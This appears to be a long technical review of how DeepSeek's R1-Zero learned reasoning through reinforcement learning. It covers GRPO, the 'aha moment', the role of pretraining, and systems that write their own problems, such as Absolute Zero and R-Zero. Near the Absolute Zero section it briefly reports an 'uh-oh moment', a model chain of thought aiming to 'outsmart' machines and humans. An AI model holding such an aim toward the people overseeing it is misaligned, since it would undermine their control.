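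This problem is probably smaller for R1-Zero, because the R1 template made DeepSeek-V3-Base answer questions more often. But a result from Qwen2.5 is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do from scratch, or even from a base model trained on ordinary web text.

Liu and colleagues also changed the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that was weak at mathematics, to see how this affected reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's average score on the same benchmarks from 3.3% to only 6.8%. A version with additional pretraining on mathematical web text rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. After further training on competition problems joined to their solutions, that version scored almost zero before reinforcement learning and 20.7% afterwards.

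These results are some of the clearest evidence that mathematical text affects what outcome reward can achieve, because the researchers varied the text while keeping the original model the same. They also show that the score before reinforcement learning can be misleading. The version with the lowest starting score improved the most, possibly because the test prompt did not match the format of its new training text.

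### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known example of learned reflection comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, where *a* is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining square root and squares again, which gives

*x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + (*a*² − *a*) = 0.

After further steps that DeepSeek leaves out, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek says the model had learned to rethink "using an anthropomorphic tone", and calls the episode an aha moment for the researchers as well.

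The model changes course in the excerpt, but the excerpt doesn't show whether the pause helped. The equation above is correct, and it factors into (*x*² − *x* − *a*)(*x*² + *x* + 1 − *a*) = 0, which can be used to find the answer. After the pause, the model squares both sides as before and considers squaring them again. The excerpt ends before the model reaches a result.

DeepSeek also counted reflective words during training. Three experts chose ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their count rose to between five and seven times its starting level. DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning plays a key role in producing long chains of reasoning.

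Longer answers could explain much of this rise. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers to the MATH questions averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model's. Its incorrect answers had also become about eight times as long. If DeepSeek counted these words per answer, a model that used them at a constant rate would show a similar increase by writing more. Words such as "but" and "however" are also common in text where the writer isn't reconsidering anything. Some of the growth in length may come from a bias in GRPO, which penalises long wrong answers too lightly.

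The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000. Its use spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this the "aha moment" and infers that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

But at almost the same time, at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. It reports that both accuracy and answer length jumped as a result. A longer limit leaves room to abandon one attempt and start another, and the model would probably write "wait" when it does so. The reported jump is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's statement that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". Some of the growth came before the change, but the late jump coincided with it.

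### Rare before training, frequent after

DeepSeek's finding that "wait" was almost absent at first is compatible with the examples from the base model if the word was rare. Liu and colleagues collected 40,000 responses from each model for their phrase counts, enough to find unusual behaviour. R1-Zero produced far more during reinforcement learning, about two million answers by step 4,000 at 512 per step. If only one answer in 10,000 had contained a useful "wait", the reward would have had about 200 to reinforce.

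Liu and colleagues also found self-reflection more often in R1-Zero than in its base model. The two studies suggest that the base model could already produce reflective text and that such text became much more common during reinforcement learning.

Neither study shows why reflection became more common. It may have done so because it led to correct answers, or because longer answers offered more opportunities for it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by repeating the training without doubling the length limit and counting reflection per thousand tokens. The studies also counted different things. DeepSeek's analysis centered on "wait," which Liu and colleagues left out of their phrase search because it produced too many false matches.

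It is also unclear how much the reflection helped. Liu and colleagues selected questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, then sampled 100 more answers to each. For each question, they compared the accuracy of answers with and without self-reflection. In nearly half of these comparisons, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

Harder questions may prompt more reflection, and comparing answers to the same question controls for this. But a model may also reflect more when an attempt is going badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection could have helped the model explore during training even if it added little afterwards.

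Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, tested the effect of reflection by directly increasing and reducing it. They compared a model's internal activity just before it wrote "wait" with its activity at similar points where no reflection followed. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's activity, which they strengthened or weakened as it generated text. Strengthening it improved accuracy by up to 12% on some benchmarks, and weakening it shortened the output by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy.

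This is better evidence that reflection can help, because the researchers changed the behaviour instead of only observing it. But the adjustment may also have changed other aspects of the reasoning, such as how thorough it was. Weakening the direction reduced accuracy only slightly, so much of the reflection the models normally produced seems to have been unnecessary.

### How reflection develops during pretraining

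Zhu and colleagues also found that the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected without help in only about 0.6% of its answers to 500 MATH problems. They then took reasoning written by a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers, and cut it off just before a word such as "wait". When given this reasoning to continue, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected 18.6% of the time, while the model that had written it did so almost every time.

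The 18.6% shows that the pretrained model could recognise places where a reflection would fit, but not that it would have reached them by itself. The borrowed text was already in the style of a reasoning model, and a base model tends to continue in the style it receives. The two models were also less closely matched than the study implies. Zhu and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-1.5B as the reasoning model's starting point, but DeepSeek's paper lists the mathematics version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so the result may not apply to a base model with less question-and-answer training.

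Essential AI avoided this last problem in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) by using OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The researchers tested 40 checkpoints, from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, on six sets of tasks in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In the first experiment, they gave each checkpoint a chain of reasoning with a deliberate mistake, followed by "Wait,", and checked whether it could still find the correct answer.

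Of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task set, 231 included at least one recovery from the mistake. A single recovery is weak evidence, because some sets contained thousands of questions. The trend over training is more informative. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of computation used in pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the task sets. In most of them, explicit mentions of the mistake also became more frequent at later checkpoints.

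After pretraining on only 198 billion tokens, about one seventy-fifth of the amount DeepSeek used, one 7-billion-parameter model found an error in its answer itself and corrected it. The prompt supplied the word "Wait," and the model continued with "we forgot the cow!"

To find out how much that word helped, the researchers repeated the test without it, and again with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". They found that accuracy with "Wait," alone fitted a simple formula:

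accuracy = *e* × *M* + (1 − *e*) × *N*

Here *e* is the share of responses that openly acknowledge an error, *M* is the accuracy when the prompt contains an admission of the mistake, and *N* is the accuracy without any prompt to reconsider. For example, if a checkpoint acknowledges an error half the time, with *M* at 60% and *N* at 20%, the formula gives 40%. A single "Wait," works as well as an admission of error, but only when the model responds by looking for an error.

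Correcting its own reasoning was harder for OLMo-2. In a second experiment, Essential AI used questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered incorrectly, and gave each checkpoint its own faulty reasoning. The models corrected themselves at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, models with more computing power acknowledged errors more often (a correlation of 0.75), but computing power was much less closely correlated with correct answers (0.26). The models learned to say that something was wrong before they could reliably fix it, which may help to explain why R1-Zero's reflective answers were often no more accurate.

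These experiments measure whether a model can reconsider after someone else has written "Wait,". Nobody inserted the word during R1-Zero's training, so the model had to write it itself. The OLMo-2 results therefore show that pretraining can teach a model to reflect when prompted, but reinforcement learning may still have taught R1-Zero to start reflecting much more often on its own.

Essential AI did not identify which texts had taught the models to reflect, and was surprised that ordinary web data had this effect. *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026) examines the narrower question of where the word "wait" comes from. It tracks the word through one base model's pretraining and mid-training, a later stage that usually uses more carefully selected text. It also compares models trained from the same base, some by zero RL and others on written reasoning traces, and tracks reinforcement learning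 from base models with and without the habit of writing "wait".

*Inherited, Not Invented* argues that reasoning models inherit "wait" from earlier training. An apparent counterexample comes from DAPO, a reinforcement learning system for language models that Yu and colleagues presented in 2025. They showed a model beginning to write "wait a moment" during training, but the paper concludes from its own measurements that this was an isolated case.

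Nobody outside DeepSeek can trace the habit in the same way for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek released the finished base model but not its pretraining text or intermediate checkpoints.

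## The reinforcement learning step, and why it needs a model that already succeeds sometimes

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve some problems, whereas a model with random weights would almost never write a correct solution. This difference matters because of how GRPO, DeepSeek's training algorithm, uses rewards to update the model.

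### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used groups of 16. A program gives each answer a reward, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, while mean(*r*) and std(*r*) are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

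Suppose all 16 answers follow the required format, so they differ only in correctness, and 2 of them are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong one about −0.38. Training then makes the two correct answers considerably more probable and the 14 wrong ones slightly less probable.

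A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If 8 of the 16 answers in a group are correct, each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If 15 are correct, each gets only +0.26, and the wrong one gets −3.87.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The same happens if all 16 are correct. R1-Zero also received a reward for following the format, so an all-wrong group could still teach it the format if only some of the answers followed it.

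Other algorithms have the same limitation. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that maximises the average reward of a model's sampled answers. REINFORCE weights each answer by its reward, so the model doesn't change when every answer in a batch gets zero reward.

GRPO uses the advantages in the quantity that it maximises, which is the average over all answers of

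min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*ᵢ

The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training increases this ratio for answers with a positive advantage and decreases it for those with a negative one. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so once an answer's probability has moved far enough in the right direction, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. The last term penalises distance from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

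DeepSeek needed the ratio because the weights changed while it was still training on the same answers. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek split them into 16 batches, one for each training step. By the last batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model wrote the answers.

### One score for the whole answer

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the final reward from an unfinished answer. AlphaGo Zero's value output similarly estimates the winner from any position. GRPO has no such network and instead compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

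*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for this choice. The second network would be about as large as the model itself, which makes training more expensive. Its task would also be difficult, because a long chain of thought may later revise or contradict what the model has already written. In DeepSeek's test on the MATH benchmark with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after tuning. Lower cost is therefore a better-supported reason than higher accuracy.

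Without value estimates, the feedback is coarse. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including mistakes in a correct solution and sound steps in a failed one. AlphaGo Zero's search gave it a separate target for each move. R1-Zero needed many answers to learn which steps were useful, because useful steps appear more often in successful answers.

### A bias towards long wrong answers

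The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. In the group with 2 correct answers, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, so a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets a penalty of 0.00076 per token, and one of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and wrong answers can grow longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

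Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias. Rewards vary least on questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, so these questions get extra weight. In a group of 16 answers, the advantages of a correct and a wrong answer differ by 2 if 8 answers are correct, but by 4.1 if only one is.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's mean, which in the example with 2 correct answers gives +0.875 for each correct answer and −0.125 for each wrong one. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers from continuing to grow longer, without harming reasoning performance. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight graphics processors.

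They found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where dividing by length does no harm because the text is packed into blocks of equal length.

It is unclear how much this bias affected R1-Zero. The equation in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, but the training code may have done so. R1-Zero's wrong answers grew roughly eightfold, which fits the bias. But its correct answers grew by a similar factor, even though the bias favours short correct answers. The bias could have lengthened them only indirectly, through habits that the model also used in its wrong answers. A more direct explanation is that longer reasoning solved more problems.

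### The training run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers over the whole run. Training took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 graphics processors, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this would have cost about $202,000, not counting the base model.

The revised version of DeepSeek's paper reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first version, from January 2025, gives the same starting value but a final accuracy of 71.0%. The two AIME exams each year contain 30 problems in total, so the difference is about two problems.

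The reason for the difference is unclear. R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are the same in both versions, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, rose from 73.3% to 75.8%. By either AIME figure, R1-Zero gained at least 55 percentage points.

### How often the base model has to succeed

Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning cannot improve a base model that never produces a correct answer. A model that succeeds very rarely has a better chance of improving, because training can generate millions of answers. The table shows what different success rates would mean for a run with R1-Zero's settings, assuming the rate is the same for every question and the model has not yet improved.

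| Chance that an answer is correct | Groups of 16 with at least one correct answer | Average wait for the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% | Less than one step |
| 1% | 15% | Less than one step |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | About 20 steps |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0016% | About 2,000 steps |

R1-Zero started with 15.6% accuracy on AIME, and at that rate almost every group of sampled answers would provide a signal. If the success rate were one in a million, the whole run would produce only about five correct answers. Each would make similar answers more likely, so training could in principle build on them, but it would have very little to learn from.

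A model with an average success rate of 15.6% may solve some problems most of the time and others never, and the ones it never solves provide no training signal at first. DeepSeek's mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads. Methods the model learned on easier problems could later help it solve harder ones, so it did not have to succeed on every question from the start.

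### The same training from random weights

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the base model's vocabulary size as 128,000 tokens. Before pretraining, the weights are small random numbers, and the network assigns every token roughly the same probability, about 1 in 128,000.

Suppose an answer earns the reward if it consists of five particular tokens. This makes the task easier than it was, because R1-Zero was also supposed to put its reasoning and answer between special tags. The chance of writing the right five tokens at random is (1/128,000)⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. In 5.3 million attempts, the expected number of successes is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is effectively zero.

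Longer answers would not change this. Even if the five tokens could appear anywhere in a text of 32,768 tokens, R1-Zero's original length limit, the expected number of successes would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A single token could be enough on multiple-choice questions if the program accepted a letter alone. About 40 of the 5.3 million attempts would then succeed. Each would almost certainly be the only success in its group and get an advantage of +3.87, so the model might learn to answer with a letter.

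But it would not learn to read. A letter that is right for one question is wrong for many others, so the reward would mainly teach the model to prefer letters to other tokens. Once the model did, about a quarter of its guesses on four-option questions would be correct, and it would get much more feedback.

Even then, the rewards could only reveal the answer key. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so their key contains at most three bits per question, or about 8 kilobytes in total. A network might memorise part of the key, but 8 kilobytes is far too little information for it to learn what the words in the questions mean.

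Self-play avoids this problem in Go because the two sides are always evenly matched. A program that played random moves against Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn as little as a random language model would from olympiad problems. When the program plays against itself, every game has a winner, however weak or strong the program is.

The difficulty of R1-Zero's questions did not adjust to the model in this way. At the start, the model could sometimes answer many of them only because of pretraining. As its accuracy rose, more groups would have contained only correct answers and so provided no training signal.

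### Attempts to start without pretraining

Researchers rarely use reinforcement learning on a language model with little or no pretraining. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes one attempt, which was meant to resemble how people acquire language. The model started with random weights and received rewards for communicating successfully in a summarisation game. It first learned to predict the next word and then alternated between prediction and the game, which was meant to make training more stable. The reward did not increase in any of four runs, and the model's output quickly turned into nonsense.

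The model also learned from text, so this was not a test of learning from outcomes alone. The training failed despite this help, which suggests that learning from outcome rewards alone would be even harder. Four runs on one game cannot show that the approach is impossible.

Another option is to make rewards more frequent. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task and rewards the model when its prediction matches the existing text. Almost any text can then supply questions with checkable answers. However, if people wrote the text, the answers are their words, so human knowledge enters through the reward.

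The predictor in Cowsik and colleagues' self-play experiment did start from random weights, but it learned from its prediction error on every byte, which provides much more information than one score at the end of an answer.

### What ties R1-Zero to its starting point

R1-Zero began with everything that DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned, but 10,400 steps of training could have replaced some of it. The penalty term in GRPO limits such drift. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If *k* is the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the current model's, GRPO estimates the divergence as

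*D* = *k* − log *k* − 1

This is zero when the two models give the answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart.

The penalty was weak for R1-Zero because DeepSeek set β to 0.001. If the current model assigns an answer twice the probability that the reference model does, *D* is about 0.19 and the penalty is about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 2.65 for a correct answer in the earlier example.

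DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty limited how far R1-Zero moved from a recent copy of itself rather than from the original base model. DeepSeek explains that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration with stability.

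Liu and colleagues leave out the penalty. When developers train a model on human preferences, a second model usually predicts what people would like, and the penalty keeps the trained model's output close to the kind of text for which those predictions are reliable. The penalty isn't needed for this purpose when a program checks answers against fixed rules.

R1-Zero still depended on the base model. Its training started from the base model's weights, and it learned only from answers it wrote itself, so a method it never tried could not earn a reward.

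Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 10% of its attempts and by geometry in 2%, and fails in the remaining 88%. The model could reach perfect accuracy in many ways, including by always using geometry. The way that keeps it closest to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, is to remove the failures and keep the 5-to-1 ratio between the two methods, so that it uses algebra in 83% of its attempts and geometry in 17%.

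Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning tends towards such nearby solutions even without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with either GRPO or SFT, then tested it on unrelated tasks to see what it had forgotten. GRPO improved the new skill and barely changed performance on the other tasks. SFT caused substantial forgetting, especially after training on mathematics.

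To find what caused the forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network on a task with several correct answers. For an image of an even digit, any even digit was correct, and likewise for odd digits. Whichever training method they used, forgetting depended almost entirely on the KL divergence between the trained and starting networks on the new task. The relationship was weaker but still clear in the language models.

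Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels were closest to the starting network's answers, and used SFT to train the network on them. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT therefore does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but it usually does because its example answers can be far from what the model would write.

The language model in these experiments was much smaller than R1-Zero and had already learned to follow instructions. A preference for nearby solutions also does not guarantee a small total change. R1-Zero's behaviour changed considerably; its answers grew eightfold in length.

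### How many weights changed

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. In the other models they examined, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

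The remaining 14% of R1-Zero's weights is still about 94 billion numbers. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed layer by layer, training changed weights in nearly every part of the network.

The comparison may also miss small changes, so the true share of weights that stayed exactly the same may be lower than 86%. The researchers counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and they used bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.006, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00003 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change.

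Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that so few weights change mainly because the model trains on text close to what it already writes. KL penalties and limits on the size of updates made little difference. Their conclusion agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation. The starting network also influences which weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a training run with a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance.

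Changing a minority of the weights can still alter a model's abilities considerably. In two smaller models, the researchers repeated the training but let only the weights that had changed the first time change again. The new versions matched or outperformed the originals on every test. The 86% figure therefore shows that R1-Zero is still largely the same network as its base model, but it does not measure how much of its reasoning ability came from pretraining.

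### How much information the rewards carried

A reward for correctness has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Over the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero wrote during training, that comes to about 0.7 megabytes, and the format reward could at most double it. Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. Storing them at 17 bits each, enough to distinguish 128,000 possible tokens, would take about 31 terabytes. Much of the text is predictable, so it contains less information than this, but still far more than the rewards.

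The difference in computation was much smaller. DeepSeek used 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and another 119,000 to extend the length of text the model could handle. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 3.6% of that total. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation for each bit of reward, because the model may have to write thousands of tokens to receive a single score.

R1-Zero could have learned a lot from reinforcement learning even though its rewards carried few bits. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games, so its wins and losses carried about 0.6 megabytes of information. That is slightly less than R1-Zero's rewards for correctness carried, yet AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee from a random start.

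AlphaGo Zero could learn from scratch because the rules of Go determine which moves are good. Its search worked out some of the rules' consequences, and the results of the games helped correct its judgement. R1-Zero may have benefited similarly, since the solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself. The model could work out possible solutions, and the reward showed which were correct.

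The meanings of English and Chinese words do not follow from any rule R1-Zero could have worked out, and its rewards carried far too little information to teach them, so it had to get its knowledge of language from the base model.

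## Human-written problems, answers and instructions, and attempts to do without them

R1-Zero's reward depended on questions with known answers, and people had written most of the questions and answers. DeepSeek also chose the prompt and rewarded responses that followed a particular layout. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to do without human-written questions and answers by having a language model write its own.

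### The questions and their answers

*DeepSeek-R1* describes four sets of reasoning problems, all in Chinese or English:

| Subject | Questions | Content | How a program checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems | Compares it with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Programming contests and bug fixing | Runs the code on test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them on chemistry | Compares it with the correct option |
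| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers and puzzles | Compares it with the correct option or number |

Someone had to write each competition problem and work out its answer. The bug-fixing tasks come from real reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task includes the faulty program and tests that it fails.

Models can help write test cases, but DeepSeek relied on existing solutions to check them. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems while preparing R1's cold-start data, and had one of its older models write programs that generated possible tests for them. It then used correct submissions to discard faulty tests, and incorrect submissions to find the tests that exposed mistakes.

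Part of the logic set is synthetic. One program converted contest problems and their test cases into questions about a program's inputs and outputs. Other synthetic questions follow familiar puzzle types, such as ciphers and the 24 game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. A program can compare "12" with a reference answer, but a proof question has no short answer to compare. The mathematics problems used to train R1-Zero therefore all had a number, an expression or an equation as the answer. The model could also receive the full reward for a flawed derivation that happened to reach the right result.

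The reported size of the training set does not match the reported length of training. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, counting repeats. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 epochs, or passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The four sets contain only 80,000, or 88,000 if the 8,000 bug-fixing problems mentioned in the text are not already included in the code set's 17,000. With that many questions, the run would have gone through the data about four times.

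Even if R1-Zero had also used R1's additional questions on helpfulness and harmlessness, they would not close the gap. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger collection than the paper describes, or the epoch figure may be wrong. The model would have written about 26 answers per question if it had 208,000 questions, and about 67 if it had 80,000.

### Exam difficulty as a curriculum

AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to generate and score its games, and self-play kept the two sides evenly matched. R1-Zero instead trained on a fixed set of questions, whose range of difficulty came from the people who wrote the exams.

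This range can work as a curriculum even if the questions come in random order, because easier questions gradually stop contributing and more of the learning comes from harder ones. GRPO learns about correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and these become rarer as accuracy rises. If every MATH problem at a given level had the same success rate, R1-Zero's gains on that benchmark would have reduced the share of mixed groups from 98% to 56% at level 4, and from almost 100% to 81% at level 5.

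A fixed collection of problems eventually runs out of harder ones. To continue in the same way, a language model would need a source of new problems that get harder as it improves.

### The prompt and the format reward

During training, DeepSeek put every question into the same short English template. According to the template, the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer. The reasoning goes between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags.

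The format reward encouraged R1-Zero to put its reasoning between the "think" tags. It had the same weight as the reward for correctness, so if each were worth one point, a response in the required format would get one point if its answer was wrong and two if it was correct.

These choices required R1-Zero to write its reasoning before its answer and keep the two separate. AlphaGo Zero had no comparable instruction, although its designers decided that it would search before each move.

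The template contained no instructions to check the work, try another method or write at length, and it did not specify a language for the reasoning. DeepSeek says it limited its instructions to structure so that it could observe how the model developed without "content-specific biases".

The template's wording may still have influenced the content, because in human writing, descriptions of someone thinking are often followed by doubts and second attempts. Researchers could test this by repeating the training with a template that asked for "working" or "calculations" instead.

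### Absolute Zero: problems from a model, answers from Python

*Absolute Zero* replaces the human questions with programming tasks that the model invents. The researchers' system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), uses a single language model both to propose tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program in the language Python, an input and the resulting output. For a program that doubles a number and adds 1, the model could get three types of question:

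- In deduction, it sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output, 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 7, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program.

The computer runs the proposed program to obtain the correct output, so nobody has to write a reference answer. It rejects programs that fail to run, use forbidden modules or give different outputs when run twice. For abduction, it accepts any input that produces the required output, even if that input differs from the proposer's.

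To estimate a task's difficulty, the system has the model try it eight times. The proposer gets no reward if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a task solved once earns 0.875 and one solved seven times earns 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve. This scheme replaces the difficulty levels that examiners had provided for R1-Zero.

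The researchers compared AZR with models trained on human-written questions. The table includes two of these, SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), which started from the same Qwen2.5-7B base model as one version of AZR. The overall score is the average of the code and mathematics scores.

| Model | Human questions in reinforcement learning | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
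| Qwen2.5-7B | None (before training) | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| with SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| with ORZ | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| with AZR | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None (before training) | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| with AZR | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

*Absolute Zero* emphasises that the best AZR model beat ORZ, the strongest of the earlier models, by 1.8 points overall. But that model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which had extra training on code. When AZR started from the same model as ORZ, it finished 1.8 points behind. Self-made tasks were therefore about as useful as 8,500 human mathematics problems, but less useful than ORZ's 57,000 questions. AZR's mathematics result is still strong, because it practised only on programs. The comparison is inexact because AZR trained for more steps than is usual for such models.

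AZR's gains also depended on its starting model. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter Coder model, 10.2 for the 7-billion model and 13.2 for the 14-billion model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, although it is slightly larger than the 7-billion Coder model.

Most of the ability to invent tasks came from pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.4 overall when the researchers trained it only to solve tasks and prompted it to propose them. Training it in both roles raised the score to 46.8. Showing the proposer earlier tasks mattered more than training it, since the score fell to 43.8 without them.

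The researchers also report what they call an "uh-oh moment", a worrying chain of thought from the Llama version in which the stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The example shows that removing human questions does not control what appears in the reasoning, though it may be an isolated piece of text that resembles science fiction.

### R-Zero: problems and answers from a model

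Python can check answers about programs, but it cannot directly check answers to most problems stated in words. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed the outside checker as well. They made two copies of a base model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the reference answer.

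The Challenger's reward depends on *p*, the share of the Solver's answers that agree with the most common one:

*r* = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

The reward is 1 if five of the ten answers agree and 0.2 if nine agree. A penalty for similar questions reduces the reward. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver trains on those for which three to seven of its ten answers agreed. The two models take turns training with GRPO.

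A majority vote only measures agreement. If the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the Solver answers 12 six times and 15 four times, training will reward 12.

Despite this weakness, R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 48.6 to 53.7. Averages elsewhere in the paper differ by up to about a point. The gains were smaller for two OctoThinker models, which are Llama models with further pretraining. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 26.6 to 29.3, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 36.4 to 38.5.

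Again, much of the benefit did not require a trained problem-writer. Questions from a Challenger that had no reinforcement learning raised the larger Qwen3 model's score to 52.1, accounting for about 3.5 points of its 5.1-point gain. For the smaller model, they accounted for about a third of the gain.

Huang and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3 model on human-labelled problems, and it averaged 50.6 on the seven tests. Training on R-Zero's own questions did almost as well, with an average of 49.9. Using R-Zero first and the human-labelled problems afterwards scored 2.35 points higher than using the human-labelled problems alone, so the model's own questions did not make the human ones redundant.

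### Why the improvement stops

R-Zero's improvement did not last. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over four rounds of training. Google's Gemini judged whether the majority answers were correct. The table also includes a version in which one model both wrote and solved the problems.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct majority answers | Score, one model | Correct majority answers |
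|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

As the problems became harder, the Solver's majority answer was wrong more often. With two models, the score rose until the third round, when more than half of the reference answers were wrong, and then dropped. With one model, it peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest a model that writes its own questions may be overconfident in its answers.

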